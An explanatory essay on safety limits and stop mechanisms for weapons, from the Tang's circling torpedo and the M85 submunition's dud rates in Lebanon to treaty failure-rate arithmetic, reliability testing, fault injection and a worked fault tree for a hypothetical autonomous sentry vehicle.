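An energy limit can act too late to protect the crew that launched the weapon. In October 1944 the American submarine Tang was attacking a Japanese convoy in the Formosa Strait. Its crew spent about an hour checking their last two torpedoes and found that the steering mechanism moved freely. The first ran true. The second turned sharply left as soon as it left its tube, circled and hit the Tang about 20 seconds after launch, according to the U.S. Navy's official damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*. Nine men survived. The captain had ordered emergency speed and tried to swing clear, but this only moved the point of impact farther aft.

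The torpedo ran on a battery. *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, a US Navy manual, gives this type a range of 4,000 yards at about 29 knots, so the battery would have run out after about four minutes, which was twelve times as long as the time available to stop the torpedo.

The warhead also had a safety delay. A small propeller, turned by the passing water, armed it after the torpedo had run about 200 yards, or 12 seconds. But this measured how far the torpedo had run, not how far it was from the submarine, and a torpedo running in a circle can cover 200 yards without getting far away. This one had run about 330 yards when it hit. An arming distance of 400 yards would probably have saved the Tang from the explosion, and it would still have suited the shots the crew fired that night, none of which were at targets closer than 600 yards. But that distance would not have protected against a torpedo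 running in a wider circle.

Other submarines had the same trouble. Cox (2017) writes in *H-008-3*, a Navy history, that the older Mark 14 torpedo also tended to run in circles and that the Navy never completely solved the problem. The submarine Tullibee had sunk in March 1944 after a circular run, though the type of torpedo is unknown. The crew of the Guardfish heard one of their own torpedoes pass over the submarine, according to a patrol report quoted by the Naval Submarine League.

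The Navy responded by developing an anti-circular-run device, which its ordnance bureau had not finished when it wrote the Tang report. According to NavWeaps, a naval weapons reference site, the specification for the later Mark 35 torpedo included such a device. In principle, the device needs to measure only how far the torpedo has turned from its launch course. If the Tang's torpedo turned at a steady rate, it had completed half a circle after about ten seconds, so a device triggered at that point would have disabled it before the warhead armed. The device should not take its heading from the gyroscope that steers the torpedo, because a faulty gyroscope could both cause the turn and hide it.

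A limit on turning is less suitable for a homing torpedo, which has to turn to follow its target, so designers added other limits. The Naval Submarine League's *Part Four* describes several. Some torpedoes had to run straight until they were near the target. On torpedoes dropped from aircraft, a "ceiling switch" turned off the homing system above a set depth, such as 40 feet, so that the torpedo could not home on friendly ships. A "floor switch" similarly protected a submerged submarine from its own torpedoes. Both switches were geographic limits in one dimension and needed only water pressure, with no map or computer. However, a ceiling switch also protected an enemy submarine on the surface.

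### The Hague rule of 1907

Governments had tried to limit stray torpedoes and mines decades before the Tang sank. The *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), signed at The Hague, took effect in January 1910. Its first article, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, forbids countries to use:

- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them
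- anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose
- torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target

Each rule ties the limit to a different event. The rule for drifting mines works like a lost-link timer, because the hour starts when a person loses control of the mine. An anchored mine can detect a physical change, such as the loss of tension in its cable. A torpedo can sink when its run ends.

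None of this would have helped the Tang, whose torpedo was still in the first seconds of its run. The convention sets no time limit for torpedoes and does not define "harmless". It also applies only if every country fighting in the war has joined it. It has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, although it has influenced customary law.

### The arithmetic of the 1996 mine protocol

*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), a treaty on land mines, is more useful to an engineer because it gives failure rates. It distinguishes three ways a munition can disable itself. A self-destruction mechanism destroys the munition, while a self-neutralization mechanism makes it inoperable. In self-deactivation, the munition becomes inoperable because a part it needs, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted.

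For anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter, the protocol sets two limits. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a self-deactivation feature as a backup, and no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. If the self-destruct only just meets its limit, the backup may fail with probability q, where

0.10 × q ≤ 0.001, so q ≤ 0.01

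Out of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could remain after 30 days and ten could still work after 120, so the backup may fail in only one of every 100 mines that did not destroy themselves. If the self-destruct failed in only 2% of the 10,000 mines, the backup could fail in 5% of those 200.

The one-in-100 figure applies to mines whose self-destruct has already failed, so testing the backup on mines with a working self-destruct is not enough. Severe cold, for example, might slow both the clock and the drain on the battery. Suppose the backup fails independently 1% of the time, but 5% of self-destruct failures have a cause that also disables the backup. Then about six mines in 1,000 still work after 120 days, six times the limit.

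A battery is a good backup here because its failure often disables the mine. If the battery goes flat early, the clock may stop and the mine may not self-destruct, but a mine that needs the battery to explode can't explode either.

The protocol does not cover most autonomous weapons. It defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near the ground and set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle, which does not describe a drone searching for targets. The numbers also do not apply to anti-vehicle mines, which need these features only "to the extent feasible" when scattered from a distance. Countries could postpone compliance for older anti-personnel mines for up to nine years. The combination of an active mechanism and an exhaustible part would still suit a loitering munition that lands without exploding.

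### The M85 in Lebanon

A self-destruct that works in tests may do much worse in war. The M85 is a submunition, a small bomb that an artillery shell scatters with 48 others. Israel Military Industries gave it a self-destruct to reduce duds, and Human Rights Watch notes that experts had praised the M85 as among the most reliable submunitions in existence. Israel fired it into southern Lebanon in 2006.

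King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, compared its performance there with tests in Norway. Clearance organisations had reported 107 places where either the M85 or a nearly identical bomb without a self-destruct had landed. The researchers confirmed 19 as M85 sites and studied six in detail. A trained team searched four of those six, both on the surface and below ground. To estimate how many bombs had fallen, the researchers counted empty shells and the parts that had come off their bases, and multiplied by 49. They left out shells that had not opened properly, which lowered the failure rate. Three sites gave firm results:

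| Place | M85s scattered | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian test range, 2006 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.1% |
| Near Aytarun, first site | At most 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| Near Aytarun, second site | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The sample is small, and it is biased towards high failure rates because clearance teams would not have reported a site where every bomb exploded. At the Norwegian failure rate, a single shell would leave no duds more than half the time. The clearance charity Mines Advisory Group estimated a failure rate of only 1.5–3% at another site after a short visit, though it recommended a fuller search. The survey therefore can't give an average for the whole war, and King and colleagues did not intend it to. But at the test rate, the 392 bombs at the three sites should have left about four duds. They left 42, and biased selection is unlikely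 to explain a gap that large.

The manufacturer, IMI, reported a far lower figure. In February 2007 it told an Australian Senate inquiry that its tests showed a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which counts only duds that had armed. About half of the Lebanese duds from shells that opened normally had armed, so the comparable rate in Lebanon was around 5%. IMI's letter came before the study, so it is not a response to it. The researchers asked IMI and other Israeli sources about the similar bomb without a self-destruct mechanism and got no response, and the Israeli army had not released figures on how many bombs it fired or where. Switzerland and other countries said technical changes made their versions different, but King and colleagues thought minor changes would not affect most causes of failure.

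British forces used the M85 in Iraq in 2003, and commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. A bomb disposal expert who worked there remembered two to four duds per shell, or 4–8%, but nobody kept systematic records.

The self-destruct did little because it shared too much with the main fuze. It could work only after the bomb had armed, and it used the same detonator. In the Norwegian tests, 130 bombs did not explode as intended, and the self-destruct could not act on 95 of them because they had never armed. It destroyed 26 of the other 35, which reduced the overall failure rate only from 1.38% to 1.11%. The test range also had a hard gravel surface, which helped the main fuze work and so gave the self-destruct few chances to fail.

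A fully independent self-destruct would create another danger because, to destroy a bomb that had not armed, it would have to bypass the safety features that keep the bomb from exploding in a depot. Designers can give the self-destruct its own detonator and trigger, but if those safety features still block it, it cannot destroy munitions that fail before arming.

Unarmed duds can also explode. Norwegian researchers put 93 unarmed M85 duds in cement mixers to imitate rough handling, and 18 exploded. In April 2007 a woman in the Lebanese village of Aynata disturbed a buried M85 while gardening, and it killed her.

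American fuze officials have since written criteria for the safety features of submunitions. Ostar-Exel and Picinic list a January 2023 document that explains how such features can meet the Pentagon's 2017 policy on cluster munitions. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re Release*, which accompanies a new issue of the M85 study, rejects the idea that any submunition can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. It adds that even a 1% rate would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon, because the armies had fired so many submunitions.

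### Harm before and after the limit

A limit cannot prevent harm done before it takes effect. For example, a drone with a two-hour shutdown timer can still attack the wrong truck in its third minute.

A shorter time limit is safer, but it must leave enough time for the mission. If a drone needs 15 minutes to reach its area and 25 to search it, a two-hour timer leaves it armed for 80 minutes longer than necessary. The crew should be able to set a shorter time before launch, and the hardware should enforce a maximum. Limiting ammunition involves a similar tradeoff. Loading 60 rounds instead of 600 limits the damage from a fault, but soldiers may have to reload the gun under fire.

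Self-destruction can hurt people as well. Fragments from an M85 are probably lethal within 10 to 12 metres, whether it explodes on impact or destroys itself seconds later. A scattered mine's timer cannot detect people, so the mine may destroy itself weeks after the soldiers have left, when a farmer has returned to the field. Self-deactivation avoids the explosion but leaves the explosive on the ground, and clearance teams have to treat every munition as live because a dead one can look the same. A loitering munition should usually deactivate itself over a town, where fragments would endanger more people than the impact of an unexploded warhead, but destroying it over an empty range saves somebody from having to collect it.

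A self-destruct mechanism that fails can make clearance more dangerous. Norwegian People's Aid warns that complex mechanisms make duds less predictable. An M85 dud has two ways to explode instead of one. Disposal workers cannot neutralise an armed M85 dud by hand, although they often can with simpler American types.

An enemy can also exploit a time limit by waiting for it to expire. If a sentry gun always shuts down after 12 hours, an enemy who has watched it for a few days knows when to attack. The soldiers can put a second gun into service before the first one shuts down, or check the first gun and renew its permission in person.

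## Showing that a stop will work

An army that buys the sentry vehicle needs evidence that its gun will stop, and ordinary use provides little. The crew learns that an engine has failed the next time they try to start it, but they may not need the stop for months. Until then, a relay whose contacts have welded shut looks just like a working one.

Some stops also destroy the weapon they act on. ECSS (2008), the body that writes European space standards, notes that an explosive device on a spacecraft can function only once, so engineers cannot fully test it before its mission. They have to test identical devices and argue that the one on board is no different. The same problem arises with a drone's self-destruct and any termination system that works by crashing the aircraft.

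### How many trials without a failure

American test ranges require a termination system to work at least 999 times in 1,000, at 95% confidence. To show this by testing alone, engineers need so many trials that a worse system would almost certainly have failed at least once. If a stop works with probability R on each trial, the chance that it works n times in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. For R = 0.999, the tester needs

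0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

That means 2,995 trials without a failure, which matches the figure in the documentation for the Python package `reliability`. Here, "95% confidence" means that a stop just short of the requirement would pass the whole test no more than one time in 20.

The test can also reject good designs. A stop that fails once in 10,000 demands is ten times better than the ranges require, but it still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. A test plan that allows one failure takes about 4,740 trials.

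Running 2,995 trials is practical for a relay on a bench, where one trial a minute takes about 50 hours. Driving the whole vehicle at its boundary that many times, at five minutes a run, takes more than ten days of continuous testing. Testing a missile this way would use up 2,995 missiles.

NASA engineers found a way to predict the reliability of some one-shot devices from 20 or fewer units. Bement and Multhaup, in *Determining Functional Reliability of Pyrotechnic Mechanical Devices*, note that manufacturers usually make such devices in batches of fewer than 100, and often as few as 20. They studied a pin puller, which uses hot gas to withdraw a pin and release a mechanism. Pin pullers from a new batch had failed to move properly, even though the same supplier had built them from the same drawings as the units meant for a NASA instrument. After a redesign, the engineers measured how much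 energy the pin needed to move and how much the gas delivered, and used the difference to predict reliability.

The sentry vehicle's brake could be analyzed the same way. Suppose its spring must push with 400 newtons to hold the vehicle on the steepest slope, and ten springs from the batch average 700 newtons with a standard deviation of 50. If the forces follow a bell curve, the next spring has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of being too weak. If the same ten springs were only tested as pass or fail, the results would show only that fewer than about 26% of the batch are too weak. The bell curve estimate accounts for ordinary variation between springs but not for the chance that a fitter installs the wrong one.

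### Why testing cannot prove very reliable software

Software has no physical property, like spring force, that a tester can measure, and its required failure rate can be extremely low. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. That limit corresponds to an average of ten billion hours to failure, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

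Some engineers hoped to shorten the testing by tracking how a program's failure rate fell as they fixed bugs, then extrapolating the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug fix and on about 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

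Adding backup programs does not avoid the problem, because someone must then show that they fail independently. Suppose three programs vote, each fails once in 10,000 hours, and two or more fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An analyst who took that as proof of independence would calculate a joint failure rate of about once in 33 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

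This argument is decisive against claiming a one-in-a-billion failure rate from testing, but much weaker against a modest claim about a simple stop. Butler and Finelli accept that testing becomes feasible when a system rarely receives an input and each test is quick. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. A stop routine is closer to this kind of system than a flight controller is, and it needs a less ambitious target. At the same speed, 2,995 tests take about five minutes.

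Ashmore (2014), writing at Britain's defence research laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that putting a number on software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, finds that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". The designer of a stop should therefore claim only modest reliability for any software in it, and get the remaining protection from parts that work differently.

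Even five minutes of perfect results would not prove that the stop will work. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, warn that the arithmetic holds only if inputs occur in exactly the same proportions in the test as in use, and if the testers detect every failure. Their example is a program with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never came up in the old records but occasionally does in a new application, the program will fail there despite a perfect history. Likewise, stopping an idle sentry vehicle 2,995 times is poor evidence that the stop will work when the control program has frozen while the gun is firing.

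For a small program, such as the sentry's monitor, engineers can also prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. A proof removes the need for centuries of testing, but it would not have revealed the missing rule in the patrol-area specification.

### Faults that stay hidden between tests

A relay can pass every trial on Monday and weld shut on Tuesday, so its reliability depends on how often somebody checks it.

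Suppose hidden failures occur at a rate λ and the crew tests the relay at intervals of T. Just after a test, the chance that the relay has failed is close to zero. It rises steadily to about λT just before the next test, so the average is half that:

Average probability of failure on demand = λT / 2

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, takes its formula for the average chance of failure from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The formula multiplies the failure rate by the time between tests and halves the result. For a relay with one hidden failure per 100,000 hours and a test every 1,000 hours, that gives (1,000 / 100,000) / 2 = 0.005. The relay would fail to open on one demand in 200 on average, and on one in 100 just before a test, so the crew should test it before a patrol rather than after one.

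IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For a function that acts occasionally, each level covers a range of failure probabilities. For each range, the table adds the longest test interval that would keep the example relay within it, and the number of failure-free trials that Ladkin and Littlewood give for its upper limit at 95% confidence.

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Longest interval between relay tests | Trials without a failure |
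|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | About 20,000 hours | 30 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 2,000 hours | 300 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 200 hours | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 20 hours | 30,000 |

At 0.005, the relay is in the range for level 2. To qualify for that level, the system must also meet the standard's requirements for how engineers design and build it. For software, the standard recommends development methods but, as Ladkin and Littlewood point out, does not require anyone to demonstrate the resulting reliability. Weapons programmes that follow MIL-STD-882E instead grade software by how much control it has over hazardous hardware, so the levels are most useful to them as a comparison.

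The formula also assumes that repairs are quick and that the stop is rarely needed, meaning at most once a year and no more than twice as often as the crew tests it. If the monitor locks the gun several times a week, the standard instead limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. Level 1 then requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours, a limit the same relay would narrowly fail to meet.

A test can also leave out part of the device. HSE gives the example of a valve that a chemical plant can test fully only once every four years, which gives an average failure probability of 0.032. Testing for some of its failure modes every three months cuts this to 0.015. But testing for those modes every hour would not get it below 0.014, because the other failures could stay hidden for up to four years.

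The sentry's crew might press the stop button each morning and check that the "armed" light goes out. If the light responds to the voltage in the firing circuit, this tests the button, the wiring and the relay with almost no current flowing. It doesn't show that the relay can interrupt the gun's full current, which is when its contacts are likely to weld. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* lists other reasons why tests miss faults. A test that would find the fault may endanger workers or destroy the component, as with the canisters that suppress explosions.

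### Causing faults on purpose

Engineers can see how a stop responds to a rare fault by causing the fault deliberately, a method called fault injection. On the sentry vehicle, with the gun unloaded, they could freeze the control program while its fire output is on and time how long the firing circuit takes to lose power.

The method can find a dependency that the designers did not intend. Ladkin and Littlewood describe moderately critical software whose developer had explicitly tried to avoid any dependency on satellite navigation signals and assured the assessors that there was none. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. A sentry vehicle's monitor is worth testing the same way, in case it shares a signal with the control program.

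American fuze engineers use fault injection too. *JOTP-053* (2015), a Department of Defense test procedure, puts fuze electronics under electrical stress to reveal unexpected reactions. Its tests introduce faults before any safety feature has released and again after the first one has, because the fuze then has less protection left.

The fuze boards also need to know whether each safety feature works by itself. If a fuze with two features stays safe when it falls, one feature may have kept it safe while the other did nothing. Engineers therefore defeat one feature in an inert fuze and check that the other keeps it from arming through drops and jolts. *Fuze and ISD Qualification*, a 2007 American briefing on draft rules, requires them to demonstrate each lock individually. Janow lists these "subverted" safety tests among the requirements planned for Revision F of the main fuze standard.

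The briefing sets minimums of three or five fuzes for such tests. Five successes show only that a feature's failure rate is probably below 45%, so the tests can expose a feature that doesn't work but can't measure how reliable a working one is. Fault injection on the sentry vehicle also can't measure how often a fault occurs, only what happens after it, and it covers only the faults that somebody thought of.

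### Building a fault tree

To combine these pieces of evidence, engineers draw a fault tree. They write the accident at the top and ask what could cause it, then what could cause each of those events, until they reach failures whose probabilities they can estimate. The branches join in two ways:

- An AND gate means that every event below it has to happen. If the events are independent, their probabilities multiply, so two one-in-100 failures give one in 10,000.
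- An OR gate means that any one of the events is enough. For independent events with probabilities A and B, the result is A + B − AB.

Redington explains the subtraction with coins. The chance of at least one head in two tosses is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25, or 75%. Without the subtraction, the result would be 100% for two tosses and 150% for three. The subtraction barely matters when probabilities are small, but it matters for software because Army guidance puts software's failure probability close to 100%.

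That pessimistic figure also simplifies the tree, because an analyst can delete everything below the control program's branch and check only the remaining barriers.

Very small probabilities are also suspect, because the fault that actually happens may not be in the fault tree. Redington thinks an analysis that depends on probabilities below one in a trillion misses the point. In one case from Redington's career, certified components failed because somebody had marked them "pass".

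### A worked example

Suppose the designers give the sentry vehicle five barriers. The control program can close one relay in the firing circuit, but the gun fires only if a second relay is also closed.

- The firing interlock is a separate unit that controls the second relay. It opens the relay after a one-second burst and will not close it again until the program has withdrawn its fire signal and sent a new one.
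- The sector cutout opens the firing circuit directly whenever the barrel points towards the barracks.
- The monitor applies the brakes and opens the second relay if the satellite position disagrees with the wheel counter and compass, or if the vehicle gets too close to its boundary.
- The termination receiver opens the second relay when the operator sends a stop command, or after half a second without a permission signal.
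- The timer cuts the gun's power supply after two hours, through a switch of its own.

No barrier deals with all five of the following faults:

| Fault | Firing interlock | Sector cutout | Monitor | Termination receiver | Timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire output frozen on | Stops the gun after one second | Helps only towards the barracks | No help | Stops the gun once the operator reacts | Too late |
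| Wrong but valid fire commands | Limits each burst, but allows the next | Helps only towards the barracks | No help | Stops the gun once the operator reacts | Too late |
| False satellite position | No help | May protect the wrong direction | Stops the vehicle and locks the gun | Helps if the operator notices | Limits the time at risk |
| Lost link | No help | Still works | Keeps the vehicle in its area | Locks the gun after half a second | Ends the patrol's firing |
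| Second relay stuck closed | Cannot stop the gun | Still works | Stops the vehicle but not the gun | Cannot stop the gun | Cuts the power after two hours |

A stuck second relay does not fire the gun by itself, but it stays hidden until the control program issues a bad command, and then it disables three barriers at once.

A small fault tree shows how much this matters. The accident at the top is that the fire output freezes on and the gun keeps firing for more than five seconds. The barrel is pointing in a permitted direction, so the cutout doesn't help, and the monitor checks only where the vehicle is. All the numbers are invented for illustration, except that the relay's comes from the formula above:

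- The fire output freezes on: 1, by assumption
- AND the firing circuit stays closed: 0.0060, because either
  - the second relay is stuck: 0.005
  - OR nothing tells it to open: 0.0010, because both
    - the interlock fails to end the burst: 0.01
    - AND the operator's stop fails: 0.1009, because either the operator does not react in time (0.1) or the receiver fails (0.001)

The gun therefore keeps firing after about six freezes in 1,000, and the relay accounts for about five of those six. An analyst who treated the interlock and the receiver as completely separate, each with its own relay, would have calculated a probability of 0.0016, almost four times too low.

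The tree also shows which improvements are worth paying for:

| Change to the design | Probability that the gun keeps firing |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0060 |
| A termination receiver that never fails | 0.0060 |
| An interlock ten times as reliable | 0.0051 |
| A separate relay for the receiver | 0.0018 |
| A relay test every ten hours | 0.0011 |

The figure for a separate relay assumes, as in the earlier beta-factor example, that 5% of relay failures have a cause that disables both relays. Buying a perfect receiver would waste money in this design. Testing the relay every ten hours, or before every fifth two-hour patrol, costs almost nothing and cuts the probability of the accident by a factor of more than five. The designer should probably also fit the separate relay, since crews skip tests. The Range Commanders Council would not accept the original arrangement in a termination system, because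 its standard requires that no single failure can keep the system from working.

A demonstration for the customer could easily miss all this. To show at 95% confidence that the gun keeps firing after no more than six freezes in 1,000, the designers would need to inject 498 freezes without a failure. They could do that in a couple of days with a relay they had just checked. But the hidden fault builds up over 1,000 hours of use, so the test would give it almost no chance to appear. The designers need to pair the demonstration with records from relays that have spent months in service.

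The result also depends on which fault starts the accident. If the program instead sends repeated valid commands to shoot at the wrong truck, the interlock allows burst after burst, and only the operator can end the attack. The probability that the gun keeps firing beyond five seconds rises to about 0.105, and testing the relay more often barely changes it. The 60-round limit suggested earlier for the monitor would end that attack even if the operator never noticed it.
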